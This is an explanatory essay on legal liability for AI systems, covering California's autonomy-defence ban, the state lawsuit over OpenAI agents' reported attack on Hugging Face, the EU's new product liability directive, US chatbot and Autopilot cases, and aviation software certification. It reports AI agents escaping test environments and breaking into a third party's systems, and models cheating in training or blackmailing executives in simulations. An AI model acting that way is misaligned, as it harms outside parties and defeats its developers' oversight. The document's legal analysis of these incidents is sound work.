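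The clause also lets a defendant present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". California juries divide fault between the parties, and for losses such as pain and suffering each defendant pays only its own share. If the burst pipe had injured the neighbour and a jury could assign 40% of the fault to the agent, nobody would pay that part of her compensation for pain because, as the Children's Advocacy Institute points out, an AI has no insurance or bank account. An AI system is presumably not a "person or entity", so the jury would have to divide the fault among people and companies. But the manager could still blame the developer for not building in a minimum temperature, and the developer could blame the manager for not setting one. Companies will probably use this argument more than the one California has banned.

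The ban is therefore quite narrow. The manager may still argue that no careful person would have expected an agent to do this, but may not argue that the agent's independence is itself an excuse. The same expert evidence about that independence could support either argument. Clause (b) also seems to bar a claim that the agent broke the chain of causation if the manager relies only on the agent's autonomy, but clause (c) protects other evidence about causation.

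Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called the law a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, made a more modest claim, telling the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would not make it easier for claimants to prove their case. That seems right. The Children's Advocacy Institute compared the rule to a dog-bite lawsuit, in which a negligent owner cannot blame the dog. But a dog owner in California is usually liable even without negligence, whereas the neighbour still has to prove that the property manager was careless.

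### The suit over Hugging Face

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

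The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. It is not suing for negligence, but much of the complaint reads like a negligence case. The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI knew the danger, removed protections that it builds into its public models, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

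In the same complaint, the lawyers write that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". Harm can still be foreseeable when behavior is unpredictable. Someone who keeps a tiger in a weak cage can foresee that it may hurt somebody without knowing whom or when. The state has to show that a careful company would have expected agents with these skills, in this environment, to break into somebody's computers, but not that OpenAI predicted they would choose Hugging Face.

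The allegations about monitoring depend even less on whether OpenAI could have predicted the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. Even a company that did not foresee the attack could have noticed it by the second morning.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count many more violations, such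 as one for every customer OpenAI misled. Even then, the court orders may well matter more than the money.

Section 1714.46 may not matter much in this case. It applies when an AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the People of California, while the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's public reply also did not rely on the defence the section bans. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement to CNBC in which the company said that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. The company complained of being singled out for a problem that has "been identified by every major AI lab".

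This reply could help OpenAI argue that it was as careful as its competitors, since they may all have the same problem. But if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly say that nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI could also be liable even if it was as careful as everyone else. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

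### Do companies pay for publishing their failures?

AI companies publish a lot about how their models misbehave. Anthropic, for example, has described models that cheat in training, blackmail executives in simulations and work around restrictions on real websites. Each report makes it harder for Anthropic, or any developer that reads it, to call a later, similar incident unforeseeable. California is already using OpenAI's past warnings this way, pointing out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

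If a developer publishes its failures, it gives future claimants evidence of what it knew, but if it keeps quiet, it may face a claim that it misled the public. OpenAI has faced both problems. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that the company publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents.

OpenAI's warnings helped it in *Walters*, where the judge treated its notices about ChatGPT's errors as a sign of care. The journalist who asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit had seen the notices and could check the answer. Hugging Face, however, was not part of OpenAI's test, and a general warning about AI-powered hacking gave it no way to stop the test or make it safer. So a company can reasonably use a warning to protect itself against claims by people who choose to rely on its system, but not against claims by strangers.

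A court also has to decide how precisely a defendant must have foreseen the harm. Every harm is foreseeable if it is enough to know that AI systems sometimes do unexpected things, but almost none is if the defendant must have foreseen the exact sequence of events. The majority in *Quoine* came close to requiring the exact sequence. In negligence, the sensible level is in between, and a published report can help to set it. A developer that has read about agents escaping from badly sealed tests should expect its own agents to try to escape, but that report would not put it on notice that a heating agent might impersonate a neighbour.

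Foreseeability also depends on who the defendant is. A reasonable AI lab reads its competitors' incident reports, but a reasonable property manager probably does not. As reports accumulate, developers will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen what their systems did. Many of the businesses using those systems can still argue this, unless the developers pass the warnings on.

Keeping quiet would not protect a developer very well, because claimants can usually demand its internal records once a lawsuit starts. Still, a company's lawyers may advise staff to investigate less and write less down. American aviation law deals with a similar problem by barring claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can still use the underlying facts. Legislators could treat AI incident reports the same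 way. This would protect candour, but it would not be worth doing if it also hid what a company knew before the harm.

### Liability for what nobody intended

Some members of Congress want to go further than California. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act that would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

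The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is broader. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among the most comprehensive proposals so far. It was still a discussion draft in early December 2026.

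Under this clause, "nobody programmed it to do that" would help the claimant instead of the company. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI over the test, would clearly be a third party, and the agents' attack would clearly be an unintended action. If claimants still had to prove that the developer was careless, the clause would add little to the ordinary law of negligence. Otherwise, it would impose liability without fault, and the neighbour in the heating case could recover from the agent's developer without identifying a precaution that the developer had failed to take.

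The word "unintended" could also cause disputes. If a criminal tells a model to break into a company and it does, the developer could argue that the action was intended, because the criminal intended it. If the criminal asks only for "everything you can find" about the company and the model breaks in to get it, it is arguable whether the break-in was intended. The clause would be clearer if it named the person whose intention counts.

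### Autonomy as an argument

Under the SAFE AI Act, claimants would have reason to describe AI systems as acting on their own, and developers to look for a human who wanted the result. In an ordinary negligence case, each side would have reason to argue the opposite. Soh warned in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* (2023) that lawyers can easily use talk of AI autonomy to support whichever legal conclusion they want.

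Soh draws on attribution theory, the psychology of how people explain events. People tend to explain behaviour by someone's character and overlook the situation. To show that judges do this too, Soh discusses *Miller v Jackson* (1977), an English case about cricket balls landing in a family's garden. Lord Denning, who sided with the cricket club, described the family as newcomers who were no lovers of cricket and had asked the court to stop the game. On the same evidence, the judges who found the club liable described people trying to pick raspberries while balls fell "like thunderbolts from the heavens". If a judge can make a cricket ball sound like the main actor, it is easy to do the same with a machine that answers questions.

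The European Parliament changed its description of AI in a similar way. In 2017 it proposed a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. By 2020 it considered this unnecessary, reasoning that what AI systems do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Soh points out that the technology had not become less sophisticated in between.

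Engineers have tried to avoid the problem through careful wording. The Society of Automotive Engineers, whose levels of driving automation most lawyers use, avoids the word "autonomous" even for cars that need no driver. It argues that autonomy means self-government in law, whereas these cars follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. Engineering also has a looser definition of autonomy, which requires only that a system can make decisions independently, and a thermostat might meet it.

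Companies also benefit from the ambiguity outside court. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, after one of Glimpse AI's companion chatbots urged a user to die by suicide, the company declined to act and called moderating such conversations "censorship" of its AI's "language and thoughts".

Soh's warning is useful, but the proposed remedy goes too far. Soh argues that lawyers should see AI systems as constrained by their programming, and that people write, control and continually rewrite how these systems make decisions. This is close to the premise that learned systems have undermined. People wrote the heating agent's training program and chose its reward, but nobody wrote the decision to turn off the heating in an empty flat. A court can accept that and still hold the manager liable, because the neighbour's case rests on the lack of a minimum temperature, whether or not anyone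 calls the agent autonomous.

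## How has product liability been changed for software that learns?

To win in negligence, the neighbour in the heating case has to identify something that a careful property manager would have done. In product liability, by contrast, a manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect in its product injures someone, however careful the manufacturer was. In Europe, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In many US states, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits.

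Product liability seems well suited to learned systems, because a court can judge how a machine behaves without finding out who wrote the behaviour or what they intended. But legislators designed the older rules for goods that stay the same after they leave the factory.

### The 1985 rules and a robot on the stairs

Under the European directive of 1985, a victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The manufacturer then had several defences, two of which matter most for software. It could show that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time (the development-risk defence).

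These rules suit a fixed program fairly well. If a bug in a washing machine's software lets the door open during a spin, the bug was there on the day of sale, even if five years pass before it hurts anyone. An engineer can examine an identical machine and find the faulty line of code.

The main doubt was whether the 1985 directive covered software sold on its own, because it defined a product as any movable thing, plus electricity. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Lawyers disagreed about whether a downloaded app was more like a washing machine, which the directive covered, or the column's advice, which it did not.

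Suppose a company sells a robot that carries things around the home, and trains a neural network to control its movements. For eight months, the robot waits for the stairs to clear before using them. The company then retrains the network to make deliveries faster and sends the new weights to every robot. The robot starts overtaking people on the stairs, although nobody at the company wrote an instruction to do so. It knocks its owner down and breaks her hip.

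Under the 1985 rules, the company's best defence is that the robot was safe when sold. The owner could reply that the update was a separate product, but then she would have to show that software sold on its own counts as a product. She could also claim that the robot was defective from the start because it could accept a dangerous update, although it had behaved perfectly for eight months. Even if either argument succeeded, she would have to prove a defect in a network that nobody can read, and the directive gave her no right to see the company's files. She could easily lose, whereas her case would have been fairly simple if the robot had overtaken people from the first day.

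### Software becomes a product

The EU has replaced those rules with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the *Directive on liability for defective products*. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products first sold on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one.

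Article 4 lists software as a product. The directive's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide judges, make clear that this includes AI systems and cloud-based programs. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

The recitals also exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, so it is unclear whether the directive covers a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot recommended applying horseradish for three hours, a court could treat the answer as information, like the newspaper column, or as the behaviour of a defective program. The second view seems better, because nobody wrote the answer and the program produced it by running.

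A company counts as the manufacturer if it develops a product or sells it under its own name. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a business that puts its brand on an AI agent therefore takes on a manufacturer's liability, and it cannot use its terms of sale to avoid liability to the victim. If another company supplied a defective model inside the agent, the victim can claim full compensation from either company.

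### Behaviour that develops after the sale

The most important change for learned systems is in Article 7, which now requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale, and the effect of that learning, when they decide whether the product is defective. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that people can legitimately expect manufacturers to design software that prevents dangerous behaviour. A manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

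The directive almost reverses the argument that nobody programmed the system to do what it did. Under the directive, a company's decision to sell something that can change in unexpected ways is a reason to hold the company liable. California stops companies from using an AI's autonomy as a defense, but the claimant still has to prove negligence.

Courts must also consider when the product left the manufacturer's control, which may be long after the sale. Under Article 4, a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates, either itself or through another company. Article 11 keeps the defence that a defect arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software within the manufacturer's control. The robot company sent the update itself, so it can no longer defend itself by showing that the robot worked properly for eight months.

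The result would probably be the same if the robot had learned to overtake people from its own experience in the owner's house, because the recitals mention machine-learning algorithms alongside updates. The case is harder if a device keeps learning but its maker cannot update it. The maker could argue that it lost control of the device when it was sold, and the victim would have to reply that the device's ability to learn dangerous behaviour was already a defect at that point.

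A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to send an update that a product needs to stay safe. The directive does not require companies to provide updates, so a company can stop supporting an old robot, but it may have to pay if someone is hurt as a result. If an injured owner carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the injury, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation.

Some updates change a product so much that the law treats it as a new one. Unless product safety rules set a different test, this happens when a change creates or increases a danger and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. According to the recitals, an AI system's continuous learning can have this effect. The ten-year limit on claims restarts after such a change. It seems that a robot sold in November 2026 could also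 come under the new directive after a big enough change in 2027, although a company that had foreseen such changes in its risk assessment could argue otherwise.

### Proving a defect in a network

The owner still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. First, under Article 9, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible. A video of the robot waiting in March and overtaking in April might be enough. She could then ask for the company's test results, its reports of similar accidents and the reward used to train the robot.

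Billions of weights would be useless to the claimant on their own, so courts can also require a company to present its evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals, the company may have to create new documents by compiling what it already holds. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets.

If the company does not disclose what it should, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume this if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. A robot that knocks its owner down the stairs might also count as one, though the company would probably reply that the robot was working normally and the owner had stepped into its path.

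The last presumption is the one most clearly aimed at learned systems. If proving a defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals list machine learning as an example of complex technology. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The company can challenge all of these presumptions.

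The owner's expert may not need to read the network at all. Suppose the company kept both sets of weights, and the expert runs each through 1,000 simulated trips past a person on the stairs. The old weights cause 2 collisions and the new ones cause 60. If the simulation is realistic, the share of collisions that the update explains is:

(60 − 2) / 60 ≈ 97%

This is good evidence that the update caused her fall, and comparable evidence would be hard to get for a kettle. If the new weights had caused only 3 collisions, the update would account for only one of them, and she might have to argue that the robot was too dangerous even before the update.

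The directive does not say how many collisions make a robot defective. Judges have to decide what safety the public is entitled to expect, and a robot's average safety record may not be enough to decide that. A robot that prevents more falls than it causes could still be defective if it knocks people over in a way that a simple speed limit would prevent. The company also cannot avoid liability just by warning people, because the recitals state that listing every conceivable side effect does not make a defective product safe. This is stricter than the approach in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat a defamation claim.

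The recitals allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, so the first successful case could help other owners. Robots running identical weights seem a natural example. But if the company releases a better update after the accident, that does not by itself prove the earlier version was defective.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

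Article 11 keeps the development-risk defence, under which a company escapes liability if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not by what the company itself knew. The defence is therefore narrower than arguing in a negligence case that a reasonable company would not have foreseen the harm.

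The relevant period is also longer for products still within the manufacturer's control. The article is slightly ambiguous because it refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" during the period of control, but the recitals mention the whole period of control. On that reading, if researchers discover a problem a year after the sale, a company that can still update its robots cannot rely on what researchers knew on the day of sale.

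The usefulness of the defence depends on what counts as the defect. Developers know that learned systems pick up unwanted behaviour, but they cannot find every example in advance. An English judge faced a similar problem in 2001 in *A v National Blood Authority*, a case brought by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried the virus, but for years they had no test to identify which bags. The judge held that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect it in a particular bag.

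If courts treat learned systems in the same way, the defence will rarely succeed, because the general risk is well known. If they ask whether the specific behaviour was discoverable, a company could use the defence for almost any strange failure. The robot company should lose on either approach, since a test with a person on the stairs would have exposed the problem. The choice of approach would matter more if the robot misbehaved only when it saw a walking stick against a striped carpet.

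Article 18 also lets countries depart from the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and six other countries have chosen to keep it, some with exceptions. Finland's draft law leaves it out, as Finnish law already does. A victim of the striped-carpet failure would therefore have a better chance of compensation in Finland than in Sweden.

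### Which losses count

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It removes the old €500 threshold for property damage. The robot's owner could recover her medical costs, her lost earnings and the price of the glasses she broke in the fall, but not the price of the robot. Whether she receives anything for pain depends on national law.

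Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and it does not cover damage to property used exclusively for work or to any data used for work. It also excludes discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses. A loan applicant wrongly refused by a bank's classifier therefore has no claim under it, and neither do traders who lose money to a spoofing agent. ActuIA reports that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they will have to bear any losses that result from giving their login details to an AI agent. The directive would not help them recover the money from the agent's maker.

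These limits exclude many of the harms that today's AI agents are most likely to cause. The directive works best for learned systems that control physical machines, such as robots and cars, and for software that injures people or destroys their personal files.

### Which countries have passed the new rules?

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

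Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026), a software developer in Austria, reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Bundestag passed Germany's law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Januschewsky also found that the Austrian parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law in November, but its proposed starting date is 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

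A delay matters because a directive is an instruction to governments, and a victim generally cannot enforce it directly against a company. If a country misses the deadline, the robot's owner would have to rely on existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. She might also be able to sue the government for the delay.

The new national laws will also differ. Freeman and colleagues note that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a company to compile new documents from its existing information, while Finland's limits courts to deciding how existing evidence is presented and rules out fines for refusing. Reed Smith finds, however, that Finland and Sweden word the "excessive difficulties" test less strictly, which could help claimants. The directive does not clearly allow that difference, so the Court of Justice may have to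 decide whether it is lawful.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases that product liability does not reach. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims against businesses that use AI, and would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful behaviour.

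The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Some politicians wanted it back after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament that divided the parties supporting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

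Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes in a house, nobody calls it innovative and people hold its manufacturer liable. She wanted a liability law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act, parts of which had not yet taken effect, and that Europe needed less regulation.

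The charger is a poor example, because the new directive already covers both chargers and AI systems that injure people at home. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is much stronger. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company, and OpenAI could argue that it had never placed its research prototype on the market or put it into service. Kokalari is right that overlapping laws are a burden, especially before anyone has seen how the first one works. But the AI Act mainly lets regulators supervise and fine companies, which does not compensate victims.

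The disagreement does not entirely follow party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, includes the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who think the recent incidents exposed gaps in the law. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintains that the AI Act is enough.

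### A chatbot app and a car in American courts

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and judges have had to decide whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III of Florida, had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app.

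In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed the product liability claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

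The *Garcia* ruling is easiest to apply to features that people write by hand, like an age check. It is harder to apply to a chatbot's replies, which are expression but also result directly from how the company trained its model. If a chatbot encourages a child to harm himself, a lawyer could argue that the words are an idea and also that the training that made them likely is a design defect. The court did not explain how to separate the two.

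*Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to trial, arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and accepted that he was partly at fault.

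In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and assessed the losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive and had exaggerated what it could do. These were all human decisions, so the claimants did not have to explain the weights of the neural networks that Autopilot partly relies on. This is a sensible way to bring a case about a learned system, but it would not help someone whose car swerved for no reason on a suitable road while the driver was paying attention.

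Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, until an expert for the claimants recovered it from the car's computer. Under the EU directive, a company that failed to disclose such data would face a presumption that its car was defective. It would also be liable for the full $129 million, because Article 13 does not let a manufacturer pay less when a third party, here the driver, was partly to blame. But it would not owe the $200 million, since the directive provides only for compensation.

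Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Suing over what a company told the public has a practical advantage, because a court can compare the company's statements with its test results and complaints without tracing a particular answer to the model's training.

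### Proposals in Congress and a British review

The AI LEAD Act would settle the question in *Garcia* nationwide by classifying AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would let victims sue developers in federal court for defective designs and inadequate warnings. A business that uses someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

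Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027. The idea still has support from both parties. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models.

Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the old European directive into UK law. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", so it remains unclear whether it covers software sold on its own. Its development-risk defence seems to protect producers more than the European one does, because it refers to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". In 2025 the Law Commission, whose 1997 advice led Parliament to relax the rules on computer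 evidence, announced a review of the Act. It planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026.

Northern Ireland cannot wait for the review because, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes, its post-Brexit arrangements require it to adopt the new directive by 9 December 2026. Once it does, the robot's owner could use the new rules on updates if she lived in Belfast, but in Liverpool she would still have to answer the argument that the robot was safe when she bought it.

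## Why do software certification standards depend on written requirements and readable code?

Courts usually deal with a machine after it has hurt someone, but aviation regulators have to decide whether software is safe enough before an aircraft carries passengers. Nobody can test the software in every situation that might arise, so certification standards control how developers get from written requirements to finished code.

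### From a requirement to a line of code

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, developers can comply with the rules by following DO-178C, and those who do should satisfy every objective for their software's level. An objective is something the developer has to show, such as that a test exists for every requirement.

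An integrity level is a grade based on how much harm a failure could do. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the number of objectives at each level. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how much of the code the tests must exercise. It covers the previous version, DO-178B, but these coverage rules have not changed.

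| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, every outcome of each decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No code coverage required |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

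The biggest drop is from Level C to Level D, where developers no longer have to produce evidence about the detailed design or the source code.

Suppose a manufacturer is writing software for an aircraft's spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift and slow the aircraft. A high-level requirement might be that the spoilers extend if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system, or if the pilot pulls a lever. Engineers refine this into low-level requirements that a programmer can code from directly. One of these might set how long a wheel sensor must detect weight before the software treats the aircraft as landed. If that delay, say 0.2 seconds, does not come from any higher requirement, the engineers record it as a "derived" requirement and send it to the aircraft's safety assessors.

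The engineers also link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow these links to find unimplemented requirements and code that serves no requirement.

Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run, is a second way to find unwanted code. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that tests based on requirements can show that the intended functions work, but cannot rule out unintended ones. If those tests never run some part of the program, the developers have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test or failed to write down a requirement. They remove code that has no purpose, but can keep code that serves a different model of the aircraft if they show that it cannot run by accident.

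### Four tests for the spoilers

The strictest measure, required at Level A, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The spoilers extend when this is true:

(A and B) or C

Here A means that the wheels are on the ground, B that the pilot has armed the system, and C that the pilot is pulling the lever. Three conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

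| Test | A | B | C | Do the spoilers extend? | Condition shown to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes | Starting point |
| 2 | False | True | False | No | A, since only A differs from test 1 |
| 3 | True | False | False | No | B, since only B differs from test 1 |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes | C, since only C differs from test 3 |

Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy the weaker rule for Level B, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. But they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten conditions B and C.

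In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference is small for the spoilers but very large for some real software. Hayhurst and colleagues report that in Level A software from five airborne systems, about 81% of the logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Trying every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

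MC/DC can still miss a serious mistake. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)". All four tests give the same results as before and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code, but the lever no longer works in the air. A reviewer who compared that line with the requirement would probably notice, and so would a tester who wrote a test for pulling the lever in flight. Even the strictest coverage rule works well only if people have a complete requirement and code they can read.

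### Two tests for a pedestrian detector

Now suppose a car has a tiny neural network that decides whether an object is a pedestrian from its height in metres and its speed in metres per second. Training has produced these weights:

first neuron = (2 × height) − 2, or 0 if that is negative

second neuron = speed − 3, or 0 if that is negative

score = first neuron − second neuron − 1

A positive score means a pedestrian. A programmer can write this as a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero, followed by a check on the final score. Apart from the loop's exit check, which any run covers, the code has only two decisions, each with one condition. Full MC/DC requires tests that make each decision both true and false.

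The first test is an adult 1.8 metres tall, walking at 1.5 metres per second. The first neuron gives 1.6 and the second would be negative, so it gives 0. The score is 0.6, so the network correctly classifies the adult as a pedestrian. The second test is a dog half a metre high, moving at 1 metre per second. Both neurons give 0 and the score is −1, so the network correctly classifies the dog as not a pedestrian. These two tests achieve full MC/DC.

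But a child 1.2 metres tall, walking at the same speed as the dog, gets a score of −0.6. The network misses every pedestrian under 1.5 metres. If training had produced −1 in the first neuron instead of −2, the network would have recognised the child. The code, the coverage and the answers in both tests would have been the same.

A network with a billion weights can run on the same kind of loop, so a few tests might cover its code as well. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single randomly chosen input ran all the code of most of the networks they tested. A developer could therefore meet DO-178C's coverage objectives for a neural network with very few tests, but would learn almost nothing about how the network behaves.

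One possible answer is to check the weights instead of the code. DO-178C has rules for data files that change how a program behaves, such as configuration tables, but developers have to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) considered this approach in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* and judged it impossible for large networks.

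### Which weight recognises a pedestrian?

Tracing fails for a similar reason. Even in the tiny detector, the minimum height of 1.5 metres comes from the 2, the −2 and the final −1 together, not from any single weight. Somebody could still work out that minimum, write it down as a derived requirement and send it to the safety team, who would immediately reject it. In a real image network, millions of weights may contribute to one decision, and each weight contributes to many decisions, so an engineer has no practical way to link weights to separate requirements.

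Detailed requirements are also difficult to write. Engineers could write a high-level requirement that the car must detect 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight, but they train a network because they cannot refine that requirement into complete rules about the camera image. The rules would have to cover people who are in wheelchairs, under umbrellas, carrying wardrobes or half hidden behind a van, and they would still leave somebody out.

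In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that the car's sensors had detected her, but that the system repeatedly changed its classification of her in the last five seconds before the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. People can make the same omission in written requirements, but a reviewer has a chance of noticing that a rule is missing from a document.

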